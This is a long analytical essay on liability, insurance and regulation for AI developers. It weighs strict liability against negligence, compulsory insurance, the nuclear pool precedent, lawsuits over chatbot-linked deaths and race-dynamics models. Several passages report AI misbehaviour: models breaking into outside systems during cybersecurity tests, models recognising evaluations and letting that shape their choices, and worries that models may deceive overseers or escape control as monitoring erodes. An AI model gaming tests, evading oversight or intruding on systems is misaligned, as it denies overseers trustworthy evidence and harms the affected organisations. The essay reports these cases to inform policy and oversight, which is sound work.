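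The other two studies suggest that a large developer might put its riskiest work in a subsidiary or leave it to a contractor. This would be hard to do with the training of a frontier model, which needs the parent's money and computers, but much easier with running risky agents for customers. A law that made parents liable for their AI subsidiaries would stop a developer from avoiding liability through a subsidiary, but it would not increase the amount the parent itself can pay.

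### How insurance could act as a regulator

Shavell considers requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this would exclude some that could easily pay for the harm they cause on average. A chemical plant might cause $100,000 of harm on average but several million dollars' worth in rare cases. A $2 million minimum would keep out an owner who had less than that but was willing to pay the $100,000.

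Compulsory insurance would let that owner operate but make it pay for the risk every year through premiums, whereas Weil's punitive damages for near misses would collect money only after smaller accidents. Insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. If the developer in the example insured itself fully against the $5 trillion catastrophe, 82% of its premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

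The effect on safety depends on what insurers can see. In Shavell's model, if the insurer can observe the firm's care and adjust the premium to match, the firm takes exactly the right amount. If the insurer can't observe it, a fully insured firm takes no care at all, because it pays the same premium whatever it does. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't judge how well the utility trains its staff, the utility may train them worse than it would if its own $200 million were at stake. (The Soviet Union banned liability insurance altogether, apparently for fear of this effect.)

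Insurers can limit moral hazard by leaving the customer to pay the first part of any loss, inspecting its premises, or refusing cover until it adopts a safeguard. Sometimes they also reduce risks for everyone, as when American car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout also cites a study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for possible discounts. These drivers were safer than others to begin with, and became 30% safer when monitored.

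The price of catastrophe insurance gives a large developer very little incentive to take precautions. Trout doubts that any company can buy more than $20 billion of commercial cover. At a fair price, a $20 billion policy against the catastrophe in the example would cost $20 million a year at a 0.10% risk and $10 million at 0.05%. Taking the precaution would therefore earn the developer a $10 million discount, on top of the $450 million it already saves. A startup worth $5 billion would save only $2.5 million in expected payments without the discount, so the same $10 million would multiply its incentive by five. Trout expects insurance to deal with the judgment-proof problem at small developers but not at the largest, where insurers would have to improve safety mainly through inspections, conditions and research.

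### What developers can buy in practice

Most existing policies were written without AI in mind. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks comes from policies that neither include nor exclude those risks, according to a report cited in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor, and Trout says brokers expect existing cover to pay for most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations.

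Insurers have begun to close these gaps. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, prepared new exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Catastrophes were already mostly uninsured. Trout says policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they limit what the insurer pays for a single event.

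Few figures on developers' insurance have been published. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is only 0.006% of $5 trillion. AI companies that can't buy enough insurance have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion settlement. Setting money aside helps victims get paid, but it doesn't bring in an outside insurer who can demand safer behavior.

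CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria insurers use to judge whether they can cover a risk, and strains five more. The most basic failure is that insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for or whether the promised safeguards exist. In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance makes firms less careful when insurers lack this kind of information.

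New companies hope to supply the missing information. A post published by the Institute for Law & AI names Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among the startups competing to help price AI risks and offer insurance specifically for them. The post's author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has an interest in the growth of this market.

Making developers liable for more kinds of harm would increase demand for insurance but also raise its price. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, a summary of work by the law professor Mark Geistfeld, argues that the usual case for strict liability leaves out this cost. If companies pass it on, customers fund victims' compensation by paying more for AI, through a system with high overheads.

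### The dispute over cyber insurance

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff think insurers have already failed a similar test. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss expanding insurance against hacking and data breaches. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked, give discounts to companies that adopted them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than the government could.

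The cyber insurance market grew, but most insurers based their prices on a customer's revenue and industry instead of its security. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains why. Insurers relied on questionnaires, and a company could truthfully report that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly. Victims hid many incidents, and hackers kept changing their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. They also had a reason not to investigate incidents closely, since their findings could help people suing their customers.

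AI has most of these problems, and evaluating a model is probably harder than checking a company's passwords. Many customers also depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) therefore argue that governments should require audits, tests and incident reports without waiting for insurers. They note that California's SB 53 relies on reporting rather than liability.

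Others read the same history more favorably. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a standard safeguard. Trout agrees that insurers can demand good practices even when they can't price each customer's risk. He adds that crude pricing still has some value, because premiums that rise with the scale of a developer's operations give it a reason to expand more slowly, even if it gets no discount for being careful.

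Trout also points out that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017 insurers paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they collected, despite the NotPetya attack, which cost them about $3 billion. But this shows only that insurers protected themselves by charging enough and excluding the worst events, which Schwarcz and Wolff don't dispute. Multi-factor authentication is better evidence for Trout's view, though it worked because experts already knew it was effective and anyone could check whether a company used it. Some AI safeguards are like this, such as controls on who can copy a model, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a model will deceive its overseers.

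### Trout's conditions for a useful mandate

Trout does not think every insurance requirement would help. If a law made thousands of AI companies buy $100 million policies and let insurers choose the exclusions, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and learn about the risk only from claims. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurance companies they own.

He would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy cover, for a short list of catastrophes that insurers could not exclude. The policies would be worth at least $2 billion, and the insurer would need a strong credit rating and could not be a captive (a subsidiary that insures its parent company). Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects nobody would offer more than about $500 million.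 The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, it would force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly.

A mutual would have access to the developers' own experts and could fund safety research that no single member would pay for. It would insure only a few customers against very large losses, so it could inspect each of them closely. Studies of pollution insurance give this idea some support. Insurance seems to reduce rare disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but to do little about frequent, minor pollution or even make it worse.

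However, the mutual's few owners would be the companies it was supposed to discipline. Trout's requirement for a strong credit rating would make it harder for them to underprice their own risk, but would not stop them from agreeing on lenient safety standards.

The liability rule also affects an insurer's incentives. Under negligence, courts often compare a company with the usual practice in its industry. Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry might then prefer to keep the standard low, because a higher one would expose more of its customers to claims. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for the harm whether or not its customer had met the standard, so it would gain from better safeguards. Negligence gives a better incentive to a developer that is uninsured and near insolvency, so a legislature has a stronger reason to choose strict liability if it requires insurance.

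### The nuclear model

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for such a scheme. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It directed liability to the plant's operator, made insurance compulsory and capped the amount the operator could owe. Insurance companies formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the cover. Each site now carries about $500 million in insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators have to contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. Together these sources would provide about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any damage beyond that.

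The pool inspects the plants, employs nuclear engineers and charges more for riskier sites. Its ratings are broadly similar to those of the government's nuclear regulator. Trout also cites a 1981 study that inferred an accident rate from insurers' premiums of one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review found that the insurers had been more accurate. Part of the difference may have been caution, since insurers charge extra when they are uncertain.

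Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not thought about. Before September 11, 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and got through COVID-19 fairly well, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Insurers and developers already expect some AI disasters, such as an engineered virus, so they can at least try to estimate those risks. They have far less information than nuclear insurers do, because reactors change slowly and engineers understand how they fail.

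A cap on liability would be a more serious weakness for AI. Suppose five developers each pledged $20 billion to a common fund and the law capped liability at the total of $100 billion. The fund would cover 2% of the $5 trillion catastrophe. The precaution that halves the risk would then save the fund only $50 million a year in expected payments. The developer taking it would save $10 million of that, compared with $450 million without the cap. Trout, who favors capped liability for AI catastrophes, replies that a high enough cap does little damage because raising it further would not make companies much more careful. Judging by this example, the cap would have to be very high. The developers would have a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents, but together they would still have less at stake than one uncapped developer.

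Trout has also suggested that the government insure the disasters that commercial insurers can't cover, and charge developers according to their risk. For the $5 trillion catastrophe, halving the risk from 0.10% to 0.05% would cut the yearly premium from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, so the developer would pay $1 billion for the precaution. The premium would work much like a tax on dangerous models, and Weil's objection to such a tax applies here too, because an official would have to estimate the risk before anything went wrong. If the official couldn't tell that the precaution had halved the risk, the premium would stay the same and the developer would have no reason to pay for the precaution.

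## What developers, regulators and courts can know and prove

Insurers, regulators and courts all have to judge how dangerous a model is. Shavell's case for liability rests partly on companies knowing their own risks better than officials do. AI developers have the training data, the unreleased models and the records of how people use their products. It is less clear whether they know enough about the risks, and liability affects how hard they look for them.

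### What developers know about their own models

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into other organizations' systems three times during cybersecurity tests. It had found these cases by searching about 141,000 records. In August, while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, the company realized that its search had missed some, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider scan of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

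Anthropic went about seven months without noticing a break-in by its own model. An outsider would probably have done worse, because the company held the records, and an inspector or a victim's lawyer would not have known which ones to request. Shavell's argument requires only that the company know more than the authorities, which it did here. But a developer can't weigh the cost of a precaution against a risk it hasn't noticed.

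More searching won't answer every question. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behavior, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

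### How liability can discourage research

A developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that victims can use against it. Its records may help them prove that the model caused their injuries, and may also show that the company knew about the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore expects lawsuits to discourage some of the research that society most needs from developers. The same records can help a company by showing that it was careful, so the effect on research depends partly on how juries use them.

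Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a flaw that would cause $200 million of harm. A $1 million test would find the flaw, and a $20 million repair would halve the harm, for a net saving of $80 million. The test is worth running because its expected saving is $8 million, which exceeds its $1 million cost.

If the developer doesn't test, its victims have little evidence and only a 20% chance of proving that the model harmed them. If it does test, its records raise that chance to 60%. The developer's expected costs are:

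| | No test | Test, and repair if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test and expected repair | $0 | $3 million |
| Expected damages under strict liability | $4 million | $6 million |
| Expected damages under negligence, if testing and repair always clear the developer | $4 million | $0 |

Under strict liability, testing raises the developer's total bill from $4 million to $9 million, so the developer prefers not to test. Under negligence, testing lowers the bill from $4 million to $3 million. But if juries blamed the developer in more than one in six cases where it had tested and made the repair, it would again save money by not testing.

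In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has to decide whether to publish a model for anyone to download. The developer may have no record of how downloaded copies are used, so victims of a cyberattack would struggle to show which model the attacker used. The developer is then less likely to be held liable if it chooses this riskier kind of release. Developers face this temptation under both liability rules, but under negligence a jury could decide that publishing the model was careless, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate.

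Under strict liability, a company owes damages whatever it knew, so some advocates of the rule might call the company's knowledge irrelevant. Ramakrishnan answers that juries award more for pain and suffering, and add punitive damages, when they think a company behaved badly. Legislatures could abolish those awards, but he thinks they shouldn't, because compensatory damages alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

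Legal scholars have looked for remedies since at least the 1990s, mostly with toxic chemicals in mind. Margaret Berger proposed in 1997 that companies should owe damages for failing to develop and share information about a product's risks, even if the victim could not prove the product caused the illness. Wendy Wagner proposed the same year that companies that had tested too little should have to disprove causation.

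A simpler remedy is to award extra damages against a developer that failed to investigate or disclose a risk. In the example, the award against the developer of an untested model would have to rise from $200 million to more than $450 million before testing became the cheaper choice under strict liability. The court would also have to decide which tests a careful developer would have run, a question that strict liability is supposed to spare courts. Victims would collect only if they could prove that the model harmed them, which is hard when nobody has studied the model. Berger's proposal avoids this problem of proof, but it would make some companies pay for illnesses they did not cause.

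Lawmakers could instead keep safety research out of court. In US federal courts, a plaintiff already generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was careless before it. A similar rule for test results would remove much of the fear, but it would also take away the victims' best evidence. Ramakrishnan prefers outside checks on how developers investigate risks. He notes that regulators can already demand tests or reports from makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods, and the new state and European disclosure laws do part of this for AI.

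Lawsuits also reveal information, because plaintiffs have to examine a company's tests, internal arguments and trade-offs to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan cites research in which this kind of investigation helped start car recalls. Liability can therefore suppress evidence before an accident and reveal it afterwards. The later discoveries can protect future users from recurring harms, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, but they would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

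### What outside evaluators could establish

Developers may avoid looking for risks, so a regulator could send in an outside reviewer. METR's reviews of Anthropic give an idea of what that reviewer could learn.

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it did neither.

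Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A journalist or customer who read the public version would have gotten too favorable a picture, which is a weakness of any law that relies on publication alone.

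METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk from models that automate AI research, because Anthropic shared extensive non-public data as well as its private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different dangers, so the extra access may not explain why the disagreement was more specific this time. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

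Outside evaluators' access has kept improving. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that in October six METR staff members began getting nearly the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the analysis they publish. Anthropic granted this access voluntarily, and a company with more to hide could refuse, but a statute could require it of every frontier developer.

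But access doesn't help if the tests are too easy. In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR's testers gave it 38 of their hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model they had evaluated had solved, and the tests could not establish the upper limit of its abilities (METR 2026). METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

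Models can also recognize that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation. Such a suspicion may not change what the model does, but Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and found that in 43% of the company's audit records, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. For three other recent models, the figure was 32% to 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, criticizes the company for giving little indication of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction.

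The size of that change matters a great deal to a regulator. Suppose 5% of models have a dangerous tendency, and a test catches 90% of them and never fails a safe model. A model that passes has only about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose dangerous models recognize the test 80% of the time and behave well when they do. The test then catches only 18% of them, and a model that passes still has about a 4% chance of being dangerous, so a law requiring the test would provide very little reassurance.

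*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review to examine how people audit and monitor models and investigate incidents. It concludes that the foundations of this work are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. The work relies partly on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. If that reasoning stops being a reliable guide to why the model acted, a jury will have a harder time deciding what went wrong.

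Regulators have some advantages over developers because they can compare several companies and require tests that a company would rather skip. But they can't obtain reliable measurements that scientists don't yet know how to make, so for now both regulators and companies have to rely heavily on judgment.

### What a victim must prove

A person who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and loss, as Vandana Joshi's case against OpenAI over the Florida shooting illustrates. She must persuade the court that OpenAI owed a legal duty of care to people like her husband, which the company disputes. She must then show that OpenAI breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable developer would have done, and that this failure caused his death. She must also prove her loss, which is the easiest of the four.

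Strict liability removes the need to prove breach but not causation. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove both that the model contributed to the injury and that the particular thing the developer did wrong contributed to it. Lawyers call the second part tortious-aspect causation. If OpenAI was careless because it had nobody reviewing dangerous conversations, Joshi has to show that a reviewer would probably have prevented the shooting.

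Causation is especially hard to prove when a developer has skipped a safety test. Suppose a developer carelessly omits a test that had a 60% chance of revealing a flaw, and would have fixed the flaw in 70% of the cases where the test revealed it. The test would then have had only a 42% chance of preventing the injury. Civil courts ordinarily require the victim to show that the test would more likely than not have prevented the injury, so the victim loses. A developer that skipped many such tests might avoid paying in every case, even though testing would have prevented 42% of the injuries.

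Weil cites this problem to argue for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed the rules when victims could not reasonably be expected to meet them. If a company failed to warn about a danger, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman became fatally ill after a government hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could show that the excess, rather than the drug itself, had caused the illness. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Under that rule, the victim of the skipped test could take the case to a jury.

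Ramakrishnan also argues that courts can judge a developer's conduct without understanding the inside of its neural network. In cases about dangerous cars, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decisions about release and the accident rate. They also don't need to explain how a driver's brain works to decide whether the driver was careless. This argument answers the worry about breach well, but it is weaker on causation, because a court may still have to ask what the model would have done if it had been trained differently.

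Ramakrishnan's proposal to let a clear malfunction count as evidence of breach would spare some victims an expensive investigation and so let them expect larger settlements. Some scholars would rather make plaintiffs investigate, because their discoveries benefit everyone. Ramakrishnan thinks it may be wrong to impose that cost on someone who probably deserves to win, and he expects plaintiffs to investigate anyway, because evidence of bad conduct increases damages.

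But the proposal helps only where a malfunction is obvious. A model that steals money has clearly malfunctioned, but one that correctly answers a question about guns may have worked as its maker intended, even if the person asking was planning a murder. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation, which could be difficult if, for example, a teenager who killed himself was already mentally ill before using the chatbot.

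Ramakrishnan suspects that carelessness would matter even under strict liability. Judges tend to accept weaker proof of causation when the defendant clearly behaved badly. If strict liability took the defendant's conduct out of the case, they might demand stronger proof, though he admits this is speculative.

### Harm that escapes a lawsuit

Suppose a release causes $10 million of harm. If there is a 50% chance that the victims sue, and a 40% chance that they win when they do, the developer expects to pay only $2 million, so it would turn down a $3 million precaution that would prevent all the harm.

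Under Shavell's formula, damages of $50 million would restore the incentive, because the victims collect only 20% of the time. Punitive damages would be $40 million on top of the $10 million loss, a ratio of 4 to 1, which is within the single-digit range the Supreme Court has suggested. If the victims collected only 5% of the time, the ratio would have to be 19 to 1. So punitive damages can correct for a moderate chance of escaping liability, but they become constitutionally doubtful when most harm never reaches a court. A court would also need to know how often similar victims fail to sue, and nobody records that.

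A lawsuit can cost a company more than the damages. If the suit cost $1 million to defend, the expected cost in the example would rise to $2.5 million. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the threat to a company's reputation deters it more than damages do. A private settlement limits that threat and lets other victims learn less from the case.

Companies most easily escape liability for harm that is spread thinly across many people. If a chatbot gave a million people poor tax advice, a class action could combine their small claims. But each user would have had a different conversation, and the company would argue that a court therefore can't decide the claims together. A state attorney general can sue on behalf of the public without persuading each user to take part.

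Several companies may also have contributed to the same injury. One trains a model, another adapts it, a third sells it as a service and a criminal misuses it. Suppose a jury assigns the criminal 70% of the blame for a $10 million loss. In a state where each party owes only its own share, the companies together owe $3 million and the victim will probably never collect the rest. Other states let the victim collect the full amount from any one defendant, so the richest company pays for the others.

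Sometimes the victim can't identify which model caused the harm. Courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug doctors gave to pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters decades later. Many daughters could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let them collect from manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. Under the same rule, three AI developers with 50%, 30% and 20% of the market would owe $5 million, $3 million and $2 million for a cyberattack that caused $10 million in damage.

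Market-share liability worked for DES because the pills were essentially identical, so a company's market share roughly matched its share of the harm. AI models have different abilities and safeguards, so dividing damages by market share would make a careful developer with many customers pay more than a careless one with few, and give neither a good reason to improve. Developers that give their models away would have no sales from which to calculate a share.

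### What the lawsuits have delivered

The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this and several similar cases on undisclosed terms. The ruling encouraged other plaintiffs, but it does not bind other courts, and because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

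Courts have also refused to extend Section 230 immunity to chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Section 230 is the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The refusals remove a defense that had stopped many suits against social media companies, but they don't help a plaintiff prove breach or causation.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the family of a teenager who killed himself alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. They say OpenAI released GPT-4o early to beat Google by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. The suit supports Ramakrishnan's prediction that plaintiffs will look for evidence of carelessness without being forced to.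 Other families have since repeated the allegation about testing, which remains unproven.

A San Francisco court is now handling many of the California suits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which should save the plaintiffs from arguing the same questions repeatedly. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits there on October 14, 2026, after about a dozen earlier ones. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who killed himself after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026) stresses that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause, so his family is evidently preparing for a dispute over causation.

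None of these suits appears to have produced a trial verdict or an appeal ruling by early December 2026. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible. Most of the plaintiffs are users or their relatives, so the courts have had fewer chances to consider what a developer owes a stranger such as Joshi's husband.

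State governments have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, seeking penalties that could run into the billions and personal liability for its chief executive, Sam Altman. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits against the company, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, prompted by incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

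States can often win a false advertising case by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that its product caused a particular death. This makes such suits a promising way to deal with scattered harms. But they punish a developer for what it said about safety, so a developer that had promised nothing would be harder to hold liable. If the states win, companies may respond by making safer products or by publishing fewer claims about them. Laws that require specific disclosures would limit the second response.

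### Whether the suits made products safer

Several safety changes came soon after the lawsuits. Garcia sued in October 2024, and in December Character.AI announced a more restrictive model for teenagers. In October 2025 it announced a ban on open-ended conversations for users under 18, to take full effect on November 25. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week after the Raine family sued, and introduced them on September 29, 2025.

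The timing makes it plausible that the suits contributed, but they weren't the only pressure. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. Senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors the day before Character.AI announced its own ban. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Lawsuits probably helped cause some of that attention, so even the companies' executives might find it hard to separate the suits' effect from that of the other pressures.

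Meta offers a rough comparison. It had faced no prominent wrongful-death suit like Raine's over its chatbots, but in August 2025 it restricted what they could discuss with teenagers, after a Reuters investigation and the start of a Senate inquiry. Publicity and political pressure can apparently produce similar changes without a court case. To show that the lawsuits had their own effect, a researcher would need internal documents showing that a company made a change because of them, or a comparison between similar companies that faced different legal risks.

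## Whether competition between developers weakens safety, and which instrument corrects it

A developer that knows about a danger may still ignore it if a rival is about to release a similar model. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $20 billion in profit. If they release at the same time, each earns $10 billion. Either can release sooner by cutting its safety work. A developer that does this while its rival stays careful takes $18 billion of the market, but it expects to lose $4 billion from accidents that drive customers away. If both cut safety, they split the market evenly again and each still loses the $4 billion. Their earnings, in billions of dollars, are:

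| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 14 |
| A cuts safety | A 14, B 2 | A 6, B 6 |

Developer A earns $4 billion more by cutting safety, whatever developer B does. The same is true for B, so both cut safety. Neither gains an advantage over the other, and each earns $6 billion instead of the $10 billion it could have earned if neither had cut safety. Economists call this a collective action problem because everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Race dynamics are competition in which each developer cuts safety or hurries because it expects its rivals to do so.

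Some collective action problems are good for the public. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a price war, which hurts the companies but helps their customers. A race that leads companies to reduce safety can hurt both the companies and their customers.

The developers may escape the problem if they expect to compete many times. Suppose A cuts safety once and B responds by cutting it on every later release. A gains $4 billion the first time and then loses $4 billion on each later release, so A does better to stay careful if it expects several more releases. This works only if B can see what A did. Askell and colleagues also warn that very fast progress would make the race more like a game that developers play only once.

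### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, winning depends more on capability than on skipping precautions.

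A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also makes its own AI riskier by ε, which matters in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). With two fully hostile teams (e = 1) and µ = 1, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

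If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, what matters is the best team's lead over the runner-up, Δ. The best team sets its safety at Δ/e, because the runner-up would then have to take so much risk to overtake it that winning wouldn't be worth it. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
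|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Hostility between teams increases the danger, and adding competitors usually does too. But more competitors can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With the importance of skill set at µ = 5 and hostility at e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

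In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger also increases when developers know more about each other's capabilities, which surprised the researchers. This raises a concern about disclosure laws, because rivals can use a report on a new AI system's capabilities to see how far behind they are. But the leading developers already publish scores on many of the same tests, so such laws probably add little to what rivals know. Disclosure could also let rivals check each other's safety work and agree to do more of it, a possibility the model leaves out.

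The model also assumes a single prize for whoever finishes first. Askell and colleagues think AI may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and coming first may not be worth much. Followers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Developers have less reason to skip a test when being first brings less advantage.

### Why other industries don't race in the same way

Drug companies also profit from being first, but they rarely compete by skipping trials. Askell and colleagues suggest that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make these companies pay for more of the harm that unsafe products cause. These pressures "raise the 'bottom'", meaning the lowest level of safety that competition can lead to.

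They doubted that the same pressures would be strong enough for AI, partly because its risks are hard to measure and often fall on strangers. A company can also move to another country to avoid a strict national rule. And if one developer suddenly gained the equivalent of a ten-year lead, it might seize resources or undermine its rivals before customers or courts could react. They thought measures that apply in advance might work better in that case than markets and liability.

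"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that help rivals cooperate: trust, large gains from cooperating, small losses if a rival cheats, small gains from cheating, and large losses if everyone cheats. Liability and safety rules mainly reduce the gain from cheating. In the two-developer game, any penalty above $4 billion for cutting safety would make both developers careful, whether a court or an agency imposed it.

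### When regulating a race makes things worse

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a government should interfere in a race. In its model, a team that ignores safety works s times as fast as a careful one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. The simplest case is a short race in which the final prize matters far more than any earlier profit.

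Two careless teams finish s times as fast as two careful ones, but each loses its share of the prize with probability p. They therefore do better than two careful teams if s(1 − p) > 1, or p < 1 − 1/s. If careless teams work 1.5 times as fast, they do better when p is below about 33%.

But teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. A careful team gets half the prize against another careful team and nothing against a careless one. A careless team that avoids a setback gets half the prize against another careless team and the whole prize against a careful one. If a team is equally likely to face a careful or a careless rival, the careless strategy earns 3s(1 − p) times as much as the careful one. So carefulness spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% in this example.

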